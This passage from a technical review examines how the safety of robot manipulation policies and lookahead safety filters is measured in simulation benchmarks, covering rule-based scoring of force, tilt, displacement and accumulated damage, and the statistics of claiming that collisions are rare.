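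An average accuracy figure for a perception system can make a lookahead filter seem safer than it is. One network that estimated object positions from rendered images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects outside the task, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm. The network was less accurate for objects involved in the task, and at a quarter of decisions it caused the filter to register a violation that had not happened. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 points smaller with this network than with normally distributed random errors of about the same median.

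### How much of the gain comes from fallbacks

At 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where π0.5's nominal chunk was unsafe, Bolla found no safe candidate even among 64 samples. The filter then relied on its two lifting fallbacks. He also ran the two parts of the filter separately. Subtracting the shortfalls he reports from the full gain gives:

| Gain in safe episodes for π0.5 (points) | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
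|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 | 20.0 |
| Ranking only | 5.7 | 14.0 |

Using the fallbacks alone, without ranking the policy's own candidates, recovered most of the gain, and the differences from the full filter are within the statistical uncertainty. The fallbacks reduced task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. This weakens the case that ranking the policy's own candidates is the main requirement, at least for π0.5, the only policy on which Bolla tested the two parts separately. The fallback-only filter still used the exact simulator to decide whether the nominal chunk was unsafe and whether a fallback would be better.

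A learned detector might be able to trigger the fallbacks instead, but this remains untested. Because few individual decisions are dangerous, false alarms are a problem even for a detector with a high AUROC. Suppose 4% of nominal chunks are unsafe, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones. In 1,000 decisions, it would catch 32 unsafe chunks and interrupt 96 safe ones. Each unnecessary lift could take the policy into an unfamiliar state.

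The exact lookahead is too slow to use on a robot. On Bolla's eight-processor machine, with six trials running at once, a decision took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the nominal chunk was unsafe, but the robot executes only 0.25 seconds of motion between decisions. Dropping the ranking would avoid simulating most of the candidates, but even checking a safe nominal chunk took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

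## Scoring force, tilt, damage and disturbed objects

Under SafeLIBERO's collision rule, a robot gets a perfect score if it leaves the milk carton alone, even if it tips a full cup on the way or presses a bowl into the table hard enough to crack it. To catch such harms, several research groups score the whole recorded episode against a list of written rules. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supplied most of the limits that Bolla used to judge his lookahead filter. Its program logs forces, positions and joint torques while a policy runs on the ordinary LIBERO or RoboCasa tasks, and applies the rules afterwards, so the policy's behaviour and the test for task success stay the same. New rules can also be tried quickly, since scoring 600 stored episodes with an extra rule took 1.3 seconds on one processor core.

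### Rules with a margin

The rules fall into eight families:

| Measured quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm or gripper and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between the held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force at any contact | 200 N |
| Displacement of an object outside the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of the held object during transport | 15° |
| Downward slip of the object in the gripper | 2 cm |
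| Largest joint torque | 87 N·m |
| Contact between two parts of the arm | none allowed |

The two furniture rules apply only to RoboCasa and the slip rule only to LIBERO, because the other suite's logs lack the necessary signal.

Fan and colleagues write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. The general force rule is

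G[0,T] (F(t) < 200 N),

where G means "at every moment" and T is the end of the episode. A rule in this language returns a margin ρ as well as a verdict. For the force rule, the margin is the smallest value of 200 − F(t) during the episode. If the force peaks at 150 N, ρ is +50 N, and if it peaks at 201 N, ρ is −1 N. The tilt rule has a condition attached, G[0,T] (transport(t) ⇒ θ(t) < 15°), so it ignores the object's angle unless the gripper is holding it at least 5 cm up. An episode is safe if none of its margins is negative.

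Some tasks require behaviour that a rule forbids. A robot must tilt a wine bottle by about 60° to put it in a rack, and opening a drawer moves part of the furniture. The program attaches tags to each task and switches off rules that conflict with the task or don't apply to it. For example, the tilt rule is off for all LIBERO-Spatial tasks because an empty bowl can't spill. Each task has between three and seven active rules.

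A rule that is off stays off for the whole episode, which can hide violations in tasks with several stages. In one LIBERO-10 task, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it. Turning the knob switches off the displacement rule, so the rule would also miss an object the robot knocked aside while carrying the pot.

### The severity index

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a contact of 201 N the same as one of 500 N. Fan and colleagues therefore add a Violation Severity Index. Each rule has a limit τ and a severe anchor s, the value at which they consider a violation clearly severe. The depth of a violation is

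d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|).

For force, τ is 200 N and s is 400 N. A peak of 201 N has a depth of 1/200 = 0.005. A peak of 500 N gives 300/200 = 1.5, which the formula caps at 1. An episode's score is the depth of its worst violation. If a robot pushes a bottle 7 mm and tilts a cup by 20°, the depths are 2/5 = 0.4 and 5/15 = 0.33, so the episode scores 0.4. A policy's index is the average score over all its episodes, with safe ones counted as 0.

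The scale makes violations in newtons, millimetres and degrees comparable, but equal scores do not mean equal harm. The severe anchors for the main rules are mostly twice the limit, so moving a bottle 10 mm and tilting a cup 30° both score 1. Contact between parts of the arm always scores 1 because it has no measured depth, and this convention affects comparisons between policies. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B and π0.5 have nearly the same share of unsafe episodes (22.6% and 22.4%), but OpenVLA-7B's index is 0.174 and π0.5's is 0.147. OpenVLA-7B touches its own arm in about 7% of episodes, which adds 0.07 to its index, while such contact adds almost nothing to π0.5's. Without the convention, π0.5 could well have the worse score.

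Because of the cap, the index may also not reflect a filter's benefit. Filtering made collisions milder in Agarwal's static trials, but the median displacement stayed above the 10 mm anchor, so a typical collision would score 1 with or without the filter.

### How often successful episodes break a rule

Fan and colleagues scored 18 policies on LIBERO over 800 episodes each, and nine on RoboCasa-365, an expanded version of RoboCasa, over 900 episodes each. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes broke at least one rule. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successful episodes broke at least one rule. The policy with the highest task success there, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of episodes but had a safe-success rate of 44.2%.

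These are the suites' original scenes, without SafeLIBERO's added obstacles. Which violations policies commit depends heavily on the task. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, displaced objects account for 98% of the violations in successful episodes. On RoboCasa-365, excessive force accounts for 48%, tilt for 47% and displaced objects for 3%, partly because the displacement rule is active in only a third of RoboCasa-365 episodes.

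Among the policies that ran from matching starting states, the robot broke a rule in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones. A filter that turns failures into successes could therefore also reduce harm, though the two rates don't show whether the violations caused the failures.

Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the rules. When policies moved an item from a drawer to the counter in RoboCasa-365, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. In a LIBERO task that involves turning a knob, even the policy that broke rules least often did so in 89.5% of its successes. If these tasks require contact that breaks the rules, a filter that enforced the rules would prevent the robot from finishing. Otherwise, a gentler motion exists that none of the policies has learned. Fan and colleagues do not settle which is true, and treat such tasks as candidates for a relaxed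 rule.

Two of the eight families had no recorded violations. No policy exceeded the torque limit, but that limit is lenient for the wrist because the program applies the larger joints' 87 N·m limit to the whole arm. No object slipped 2 cm in a LIBERO gripper either, although the target slipped or fell in 6 of 28 lifts in a small trial on a different, physical arm.

### How much depends on the limits

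In an appendix, Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with other limits. The table shows averages over all policies, with the share of safe episodes converted to the share of unsafe ones:

| Limits | Unsafe episodes, LIBERO | Unsafe episodes, RoboCasa-365 | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.9% | 50.9% | 19.6% | 45.9% |
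| Force 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Displacement 10 mm | 19.7% | 50.8% | 17.4% | 45.8% |
| Displacement 50 mm | 15.5% | 50.7% | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 20.9% | 47.0% | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force 500 N, displacement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 N·m | 5.1% | 18.2% | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The share of unsafe episodes depends most on the force limit. Raising that limit from 100 N to 500 N cuts the share by a factor of three on both suites. Under every set of limits, some successful episodes are unsafe, but a figure such as "18% to 28% unsafe" means little without the limits used.

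Fan and colleagues argue that the ranking of policies is more stable than the rates. They measure the ranking's stability with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.84 over six moderate changes to the limits, but in 33 of the 90 comparisons the new limit changed no policy's score. In the other 57, tau averaged 0.75 and the top policy stayed the same 39 times.

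Rankings by share of safe episodes were less stable when the force limit changed. Halving the limit gave a tau of 0.55, so roughly two in nine pairs of policies swapped places. With the limit raised to 500 N, the safest policy no longer ranked first alone in any of the five suites. A small difference between two filters could reverse in the same way, so a filter trial that counts force violations should report results at several limits.

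### A force limit meant for people

The 200 N limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, which limits the contact force between a robot and different regions of the human body. Fan and colleagues scored scenes with no people in them, and they describe 200 N as a stand-in for use in simulation, not a certified safety limit. They set the 400 N anchor at twice that value because the specification allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained pressure, a factor they borrow as a rule of thumb.

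The 200 N limit is meant for contact with a person, so it does not indicate when a mug or a cabinet door breaks. An egg would crack well below 200 N, while a solid worktop could take more without damage. An episode below 200 N also does not show that the robot would be safe around people, because one number can't represent the limits for every body region and no people were present. Fan and colleagues were stricter about another limit they tried, on twisting loads at contacts. They left it out of the score because it came from the arm's joints and had no justification for contacts. The 200 N limit has a similar weakness when applied to furniture.

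*LIBERO-Safety* places simulated people near the robot. In one group of tasks, the arm works with a stand-in for a person, and in another it must avoid a human hand that is holding an object and may be moving. A low collision rate shows that the robot usually avoids the hand, but not how hard the remaining contacts were.

### How accurate simulated forces are

A simulator's contact forces are less reliable than its positions, because the peak force in an impact depends on how quickly the robot stops. If a gripper with an effective mass of 1 kg hits a cabinet at 0.2 m/s and comes to rest, it loses 0.2 N·s of momentum, and the average force is that loss divided by the stopping time. The average force is 20 N if stopping takes 10 ms, 100 N if it takes 2 ms, and 400 N if it takes 0.5 ms. Materials and shapes determine the stopping time in a physical collision, but in a simulation it also depends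 on the engine's contact settings and time step, so the same collision can fall on either side of a 200 N limit.

Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo resolves contact once per time step, which smooths short, sharp impacts and makes the force values partly artefacts of the engine. Many of the force violations they recorded were short impacts of this kind. In the median LIBERO episode with excessive force, the longest period above 200 N was a single control step of 0.05 seconds. On RoboCasa-365 it was four steps.

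Counting only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The fifteen best LIBERO policies were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes, and 26% to 46% of RoboCasa-365 successes remained unsafe. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on single-step peaks. Excluding those peaks isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because a brief impact can break a glass.

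None of this shows how far the simulated forces are from measured ones. That would require comparing matched impacts in simulation and on a robot with a calibrated force sensor, which the arm in the physical trial by Fan and colleagues lacked. Until a simulator has passed such a test for the relevant contacts, its force counts are better for comparing runs with and without a filter than for predicting how often something would break. Even that comparison can mislead if the filter replaces long, gentle contacts with short, hard ones, because the physics engine may distort the two by different amounts.

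### Damage that accumulates

A limit on peak force also misses damage from weaker forces that last. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, in *OOPSIEVERSE*, instead give every object and the robot a health value that starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. At each physics step, their program splits the contact forces on an object into a part F∥ along its acceleration, which is large in impacts, and a part F⊥ at right angles to it, which they use to represent sustained loads such as squeezing. The mechanical damage in that step is

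damage = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0),

where α and β weight the two kinds of load, E is the load the object can bear, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond it. As an invented example, let α and β be 1, E be 50 N and Λ be 0.1 health points per newton. A steady squeeze of 60 N then costs one point per step, and after ten steps the object's health is 90. In their imitation-learning tests, a task counts as safely completed only if the health of every object stays above 95, so this episode would fail. A 200 N limit on peak force would register nothing.

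Similar formulas cover temperatures outside an object's safe range and contact with liquid, such as water on a laptop. These two work only in the OmniGibson simulator, because RoboCasa models neither heat nor fluids. The formulas can represent the difference between an egg and a worktop, but someone has to set the values for each object by hand.

Balaji and colleagues tested the VLA GR00T, without further training, on eight tasks or parts of tasks. It turned on a microwave in 92% of episodes but did so without damage in only 12%. It turned on a stove in 88% of episodes, but without damage in only 8%. They report 30 episodes per task, but every percentage in their table is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 episodes, not 30.

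In another task, moving an item from the counter to the microwave, GR00T succeeded in 20% of episodes and caused no damage in those successes. But health averaged 29 across all episodes. If it stayed at 100 in the successful episodes, it must have averaged about 12 in the failures. Checking only the successful episodes would have missed this damage.

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their damage formulas are approximations. They trained one policy on all the demonstrations operators had recorded without seeing the health values, and another on demonstrations with little damage, then ran each policy 20 times on a physical arm. The first policy behaved unsafely in 75% of its trials, for example by spilling water on a laptop or toppling a fragile object, and the second in 15%. This suggests that simulated health can identify safer demonstrations, but it doesn't validate the force values,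 because the researchers judged the physical trials by visible damage.

### The order of events

Some harms depend on what happened earlier in the episode. For example, a gripper may touch raw meat, but it should then be cleaned before it touches a clean bowl. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules with automata, simple programs that track which of a few states the episode is in. For this rule, the automaton starts in a "clean" state. Contact with raw food moves it to "contaminated", and cleaning moves it back. If the gripper touches the clean bowl while the state is "contaminated", the automaton records a violation.

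*SafeManip* has ten rule templates of this kind. Others require an object to settle after the robot releases it, or forbid reaching into a drawer that isn't fully open. The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of named objects, so they can be applied to new scenes. Huang and colleagues applied them to seven policies on RoboCasa-365 and LIBERO and found that higher task success did not necessarily mean safer execution.

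They also divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. This matters for filters that stop the robot early. Suppose the robot makes 100 grasps without a filter, 20 of them unstable, and 40 with one, 10 of them unstable. The filter halves the number of violations because the robot makes fewer grasps, but the share of grasps that are unstable rises from 20% to 25%.

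### Policies that look safe because they do little

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by checking whether the robot touched any task object at all. The benchmark has 200 household tasks, each with safety rules that automata check during the episode. The automata don't intervene, so the robot can still complete the task after a violation. Across more than 23,000 episodes, the robot broke a rule in 6% to 21% of the successful ones.

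Policies without training on these tasks appeared safe in 78% to 83% of episodes, but they broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the episodes where they touched a task object. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, π0.5 touched a task object in 84% of episodes instead of 41%, and its violation rate in those episodes fell from 54% to 21%. Its violation rate over all episodes would fall only from 22% (0.41 × 0.54) to 18% (0.84 × 0.21), so the plain safety rate would understate how much safer the policy became when it touched task objects.

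Filter trials can have the opposite problem, since a filter can lower the overall violation rate by holding the arm back. The violation rate among episodes with contact would reveal this, but it would leave out collisions that the filter prevented by avoiding contact, so a trial needs to report both rates.

*LIBERO-Safety* instead ends the episode as a failure at any violation, so its success rate counts only safe successes. The eight VLAs in its physical tests had all been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5, the best of them overall, succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. Most of the remaining 38.7% were probably safe failures, since the paper attributes failed episodes mainly to hesitant or oscillating motion and to reaching for the wrong object. Because episodes end at the first violation, the benchmark cannot count unsafe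 successes or record any later harm.

### What a collision-only filter trial misses

SafeLIBERO's original rule covers only the first of these harms:

| Harm | Benchmarks with a rule for it |
|---|---|
| The designated obstacle moves | SafeLIBERO |
| Another object moves | Fan and colleagues |
| The arm or held object presses too hard on furniture | Fan and colleagues, Balaji and colleagues |
| A held object tilts, slips or falls | Fan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
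| Heat or liquid damages something | Balaji and colleagues (OmniGibson only) |
| The robot does things in an unsafe order | Huang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues |
| The robot hits a person's hand | *LIBERO-Safety* |

A filter can also cause some of these harms. If the robot is carrying a full cup, a sudden swerve around the carton could spill it, and the episode would still count as a safe success under SafeLIBERO's scoring. The published results for AEGIS and VLPSA therefore do not show whether the filters made such harms more or less common.

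Among the filter trials covered so far, only Bolla's uses rules from one of these five newer benchmarks, the one by Fan and colleagues. The main experiments in the five papers score policies without a filter, and the safety improvements they report come from training. Fan and colleagues, for example, paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe ones. On LIBERO-Spatial, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% (the average of three training runs), while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Bolla's filter gained about twice as much on the same task family, but with an exact simulator, different episodes and slightly different rules. Unlike the filter, the retrained policy needs no extra computation while the robot moves.

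Rules that work well for scoring an episode may still be of little use for triggering a filter. An automaton records a violation when it happens, which is too late to prevent it. With signal temporal logic, a filter could step in as the margin ρ approaches zero, but Fan and colleagues found that the force margin rarely shrinks gradually before a violation, because the force is near zero until impact. A filter that enforces a force limit therefore has to predict contact, either from the distance and speed of approach or by simulating the action first.

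## How many simulated episodes a safety claim needs

A trial counts violations over a limited number of episodes, and the count would differ somewhat with other starting layouts and random seeds. A few hundred episodes are often enough to show that a filter reduces collisions, but showing that collisions are rare takes far more, and repeating the same few scenes adds little evidence.

### The interval around a rate

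A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time. If k of n independent episodes contain a violation, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n and the simplest interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If 160 of 1,600 episodes end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 10% ± 1.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many episodes. For a task with a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose policies, puts the margin at about 30 points with ten episodes and about 10 points with 100.

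The simple formula fails for rates near zero. With no collisions at all it gives 0% ± 0, as if the trial had proved the robot perfectly safe. The Wilson interval behaves better. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses the 95% Wilson score interval for 30 physical trials per task. For 25 successes in 30 trials, or 83.3%, the interval runs from 66.4% to 92.7%.

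When a trial has no collisions, the useful figure is an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. The arithmetic is the same for robots.

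| Independent episodes, all clean | Highest collision rate not ruled out (95%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

A filter that allows no collisions in all 1,600 episodes of a SafeLIBERO trial could therefore still allow one about every 530 episodes. A single collision in the trial would raise the upper bound on the collision rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.30%. Three million episodes of 15 seconds each would take about 520 days of simulated time, which is feasible on many computers in parallel but not on a physical arm.

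Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one collision rate over another. By this method, 1,600 clean episodes favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 3,000 to 1, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 2 to 1. Such a trial therefore gives strong evidence against frequent collisions but almost no evidence about rare ones.

### Episodes from one scene resemble each other

These bounds assume independent episodes. SafeLIBERO's 1,600 episodes come from 32 scenes with 50 layouts each, and the layouts of a scene share the same furniture, objects and instruction. If the arm tends to clip the wine bottle in one layout, it probably does so in many of the other 49.

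The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, episodes from one scene are no more alike than episodes from different scenes. If ρ is 1, every episode in a scene has the same outcome. For m episodes per scene, the effective sample size is

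n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Assume, purely for illustration, that ρ is 0.2 in SafeLIBERO. The divisor is then 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 1,600 episodes carry as much information as about 148 independent ones. With no collisions, the upper bound rises from 0.19% to about 2%. Other ways of dividing up the episodes give very different bounds at the same assumed correlation:

| Scenes | Episodes per scene | Total episodes | Effective sample size | Bound with no collisions |
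|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50 | 1,600 | 148 | 2.0% |
| 32 | 500 | 16,000 | 159 | 1.9% |
| 320 | 5 | 1,600 | 889 | 0.34% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.19% |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same scenes barely changes the bound, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 32/0.2 = 160. Spreading the original number of episodes across ten times as many scenes cuts the bound by a factor of six, but it requires building the additional scenes.

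A trial without collisions provides no estimate of its own ρ, because every scene has the same collision rate of zero. The value has to come from trials that did have collisions, or from an assumption. It can be much higher than 0.2. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a language-model benchmark with about 45 questions per maintenance rule, measured an average ρ of 0.896. Correcting for it widened the margin of error on a 75% score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

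On three RoboCasa manipulation tasks, Bolla's lookahead filter raised the share of safe episodes by 30.8 percentage points. The interval is 23.4 to 39.3 points if the three tasks are treated as fixed and only episodes vary, and 10.5 to 52.7 if the tasks are also treated as a sample of possible tasks. The narrower interval is for judging whether the filter helps on these tasks. The wider one is closer to what someone with a different task needs, but it should still be treated with caution because three tasks are very few for estimating variation between tasks. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark in which each job starts from the state the last one left, warns that corrections for dependence can be unreliable when there are few independent runs.

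### Comparing paired episodes

A comparison of two filters needs fewer episodes if both start from the same states with the same seeds. Suppose 60 of 100 episodes are safe without a filter and 70 of 100 are safe with one. If the two sets of episodes were sampled independently, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time even if the filter had no effect.

Now suppose the episodes are paired, and the filter made 12 unsafe episodes safe and 2 safe ones unsafe. The other 86 pairs had the same outcome with and without the filter, so they provide no evidence of a difference. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 14 pairs that changed. If the filter had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. A split of 10 to 0, with the same ten-point gain, would occur 0.2% of the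 time. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) applies this test to 100 matched RoboCasa episodes, five for each of 20 tasks.

McNemar's test still treats the pairs as independent, but pairs from the same scene are not. Agarwal avoids this problem by first averaging the differences within each scene. That leaves 13 numbers per condition in his moving-obstacle benchmark and 32 in the static one, however many episodes each scene contains. He then uses a permutation test. If the filter had no effect, swapping the labels "with filter" and "without filter" in any scene would change only the sign of that scene's average difference. With 13 scenes there are 2^13 = 8,192 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. When a result combines several obstacle motions, he swaps a scene's labels for all the motions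 together because they share that scene.

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. A trial that checks three rates in each of four task families makes 12 comparisons. If the filter has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one comes out below p = 0.05. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the second smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Agarwal applies the correction separately to the differences he claims in each sentence. This controls the risk of a false claim within a sentence but not across his whole paper, which contains many such sentences.

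Many evaluations are not this careful. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an audit of LIBERO results in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

### "No significant change" and "no cost"

If a test finds no significant drop in task success, the filter may not reduce success, or the trial may have been too small to detect the drop. An equivalence test distinguishes the two. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two filters count as equivalent only if the entire confidence interval for their difference lies inside that margin. Agarwal set the margin at 3 percentage points before his experiments and used 90% intervals, which amounts to testing each side of the margin at the 5% level.

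Averaged over his six obstacle motions, π0.5 completed 62.93% of tasks without a filter and 61.38% with the multi-link shield. The drop of 1.55 points is not significant, but the two rates were not shown to be equivalent within the 3-point margin either. The interval for the drop includes both zero and losses of more than 3 points. He did find that updating the obstacle's position at every control step gave a collision rate equivalent, within 3 points, to updating it every fifth step.

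His static trials show the difference more clearly. Extending protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm lowered task success from 65.62% to 61.62%, a drop he describes as not significant. This 4-point drop is larger than his own margin. An ordinary test that treated the 1,600 episodes per filter as independent would have given a p-value of about 0.02, making the drop significant. The drop is not significant when scene averages are the unit of analysis, which suggests that the effect varied a lot between scenes. The scene-based test is sounder, but it leaves the size of the true drop unknown. It could be several points, and a robot owner would be wrong to read the result as zero.

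Proving equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a large effect. If two filters each complete about 60% of 1,600 independent, unpaired episodes, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 2.85 points on either side of the observed value. It fits inside a 3-point margin only if the two observed rates are within 0.15 points of each other. Pairing narrows the interval and clustering widens it. A margin chosen after seeing the results is worthless, since a researcher could always pick one wide enough to show equivalence.

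### Stopping early

Researchers often run some episodes, look at the result and run more if it is unclear. Each time they apply a standard test to the growing data, they add another chance of a false positive. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed in numerical simulations that repeating a standard test after each new trial pushes the false-positive rate above its nominal limit.

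Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test for success-or-failure outcomes. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. STEP spreads that error rate over the trials and calculates in advance which running scores justify stopping. In three simulated comparisons with a limit of 500 trials per policy and an error rate of 1%, it needed 36 trials to separate success rates of 8.4% and 38.6%, 131 for 40.0% and 56.4%, and 225 for 0% and 3.0%. On a physical robot, 100 trials per policy were not enough to separate success rates of 68% and 76%.

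Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X of 1 and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy. The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, each pair that favours the new policy multiplies X by 1.5 and each pair that favours the old one halves it, so eight favourable pairs in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

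Graded scores can require far fewer episodes than recording only success or failure. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 episodes, N-SCORE used 598 episodes with a score that gave credit for completed subtasks, while STEP used 1,280 with success or failure alone. A filter trial could similarly score each episode as one minus its violation severity. An improvement in that score would show that average severity had fallen, but not necessarily that there were fewer collisions.

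Both tests assume that each trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. Running SafeLIBERO scene by scene breaks this assumption because the first 50 episodes all come from one scene. Drawing a random scene for each episode helps, but the result still applies only to SafeLIBERO's 32 scenes. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies. No sequential method can reduce the three million collision-free episodes needed to show that the collision rate is below one in a million. A robot that collides slightly more often than that would still complete two million episodes without a collision about 13% of the time, well above the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

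### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in use from simulated episodes that deliberately overrepresent dangerous situations. The researcher weights each episode by its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. The estimate is the sum of the failed episodes' weights divided by the total number of episodes.

Suppose a carton blocks the arm's path in one task in 1,000, and the robot hits it in 10% of those cases and never collides otherwise. The true collision rate is one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 episodes to estimate it to within 14% (one standard error). If half the test episodes include the blocking carton, 1,000 episodes are enough. About 50 of them end in a collision, and each collision is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. The estimated rate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one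 in 10,000. The method requires knowing how often cartons block the path in deployment, and it misses any kind of failure that the test distribution leaves out.

Splitting breaks a rare event into more common steps. The researcher runs many episodes, saves the simulator's state whenever the clearance falls below, say, 5 cm, and restarts several copies from each saved state with new random noise. The researcher then repeats this at 2 cm and 5 mm, until some copies make contact. If one run in ten gets through each of the four stages, the probability of contact is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Splitting requires a simulator that can restore a saved state. Bolla's exact restoration worked in MuJoCo but failed on two benchmarks that use the PhysX engine. Splitting also requires a quantity that changes gradually before the failure, such as clearance, rather than contact force, which usually jumps from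 zero.

Other methods look only for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm picks disturbances, such as camera noise or a moving hand, and is rewarded for causing a failure with the most likely disturbances possible. Adversarial placement moves an object around the scene until the robot hits it. *RoboMD* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a search policy that finds conditions in which a manipulation policy fails, then uses those conditions to improve the manipulation policy. *RADIUM* (2024) samples from the distribution of likely failures and adjusts the policy to avoid them.

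*ROBOGATE* (2026) shows how large a space such a search has to cover. It describes a pick-and-place trial by eight parameters, including friction (0.05 to 1.2), object mass (50 g to 2 kg), object size (2 to 12 cm) and number of obstacles (up to five). Even four values of each parameter would give 65,536 combinations, so *ROBOGATE* samples in two stages and concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. It sorts failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, and tolerates no collisions.

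The share of attempts that end in failure in such a search mostly reflects how well the algorithm searches, so 40 collisions in 100 attempts does not mean the filter fails 40% of the time. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found something in a worse system. Kaur quantifies this for language models, and the same calculation works for filters. Suppose a search finds a collision 90% of the time if the filter is bad and 10% of the time if it is good. An unsuccessful search is then 9 times as likely with a good filter as with a bad one (0.9 against 0.1). If the search also finds a collision 85% of the time with a good filter, for instance because it is allowed to drop a bottle directly onto the gripper, an unsuccessful search is only 1.5 times as likely with a good filter (0.15 against 0.1).

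### From provoked collisions to a rate in use

SafeLIBERO is itself a simple form of adversarial placement, and in the trials by Wilkinson and colleagues the unfiltered policy collided in more than three episodes out of four. Nobody would expect a robot in a kitchen to knock something over that often. To convert the benchmark's rate into a rate in use, one needs the exposure frequency e, the share of tasks in which an obstacle gets in the way as it does in these scenes:

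rate in use = e × (rate in provoked scenes) + (1 − e) × (rate in ordinary scenes).

The table applies this to the 76.9% collision rate without a filter and the 8.8% rate with VLPSA. The exposure frequencies are invented, and the calculation assumes no collisions in ordinary scenes.

| Assumed exposure | Collisions per 10,000 tasks, no filter | Collisions per 10,000 tasks, VLPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10 | 769 | 88 |
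| 1 task in 50 | 154 | 18 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The filter's relative benefit is the same in every row, but the number of collisions varies by a factor of 100. This range is far wider than the statistical uncertainty in either benchmark rate, and narrowing it would require observations of real kitchens or workshops rather than more simulated episodes.

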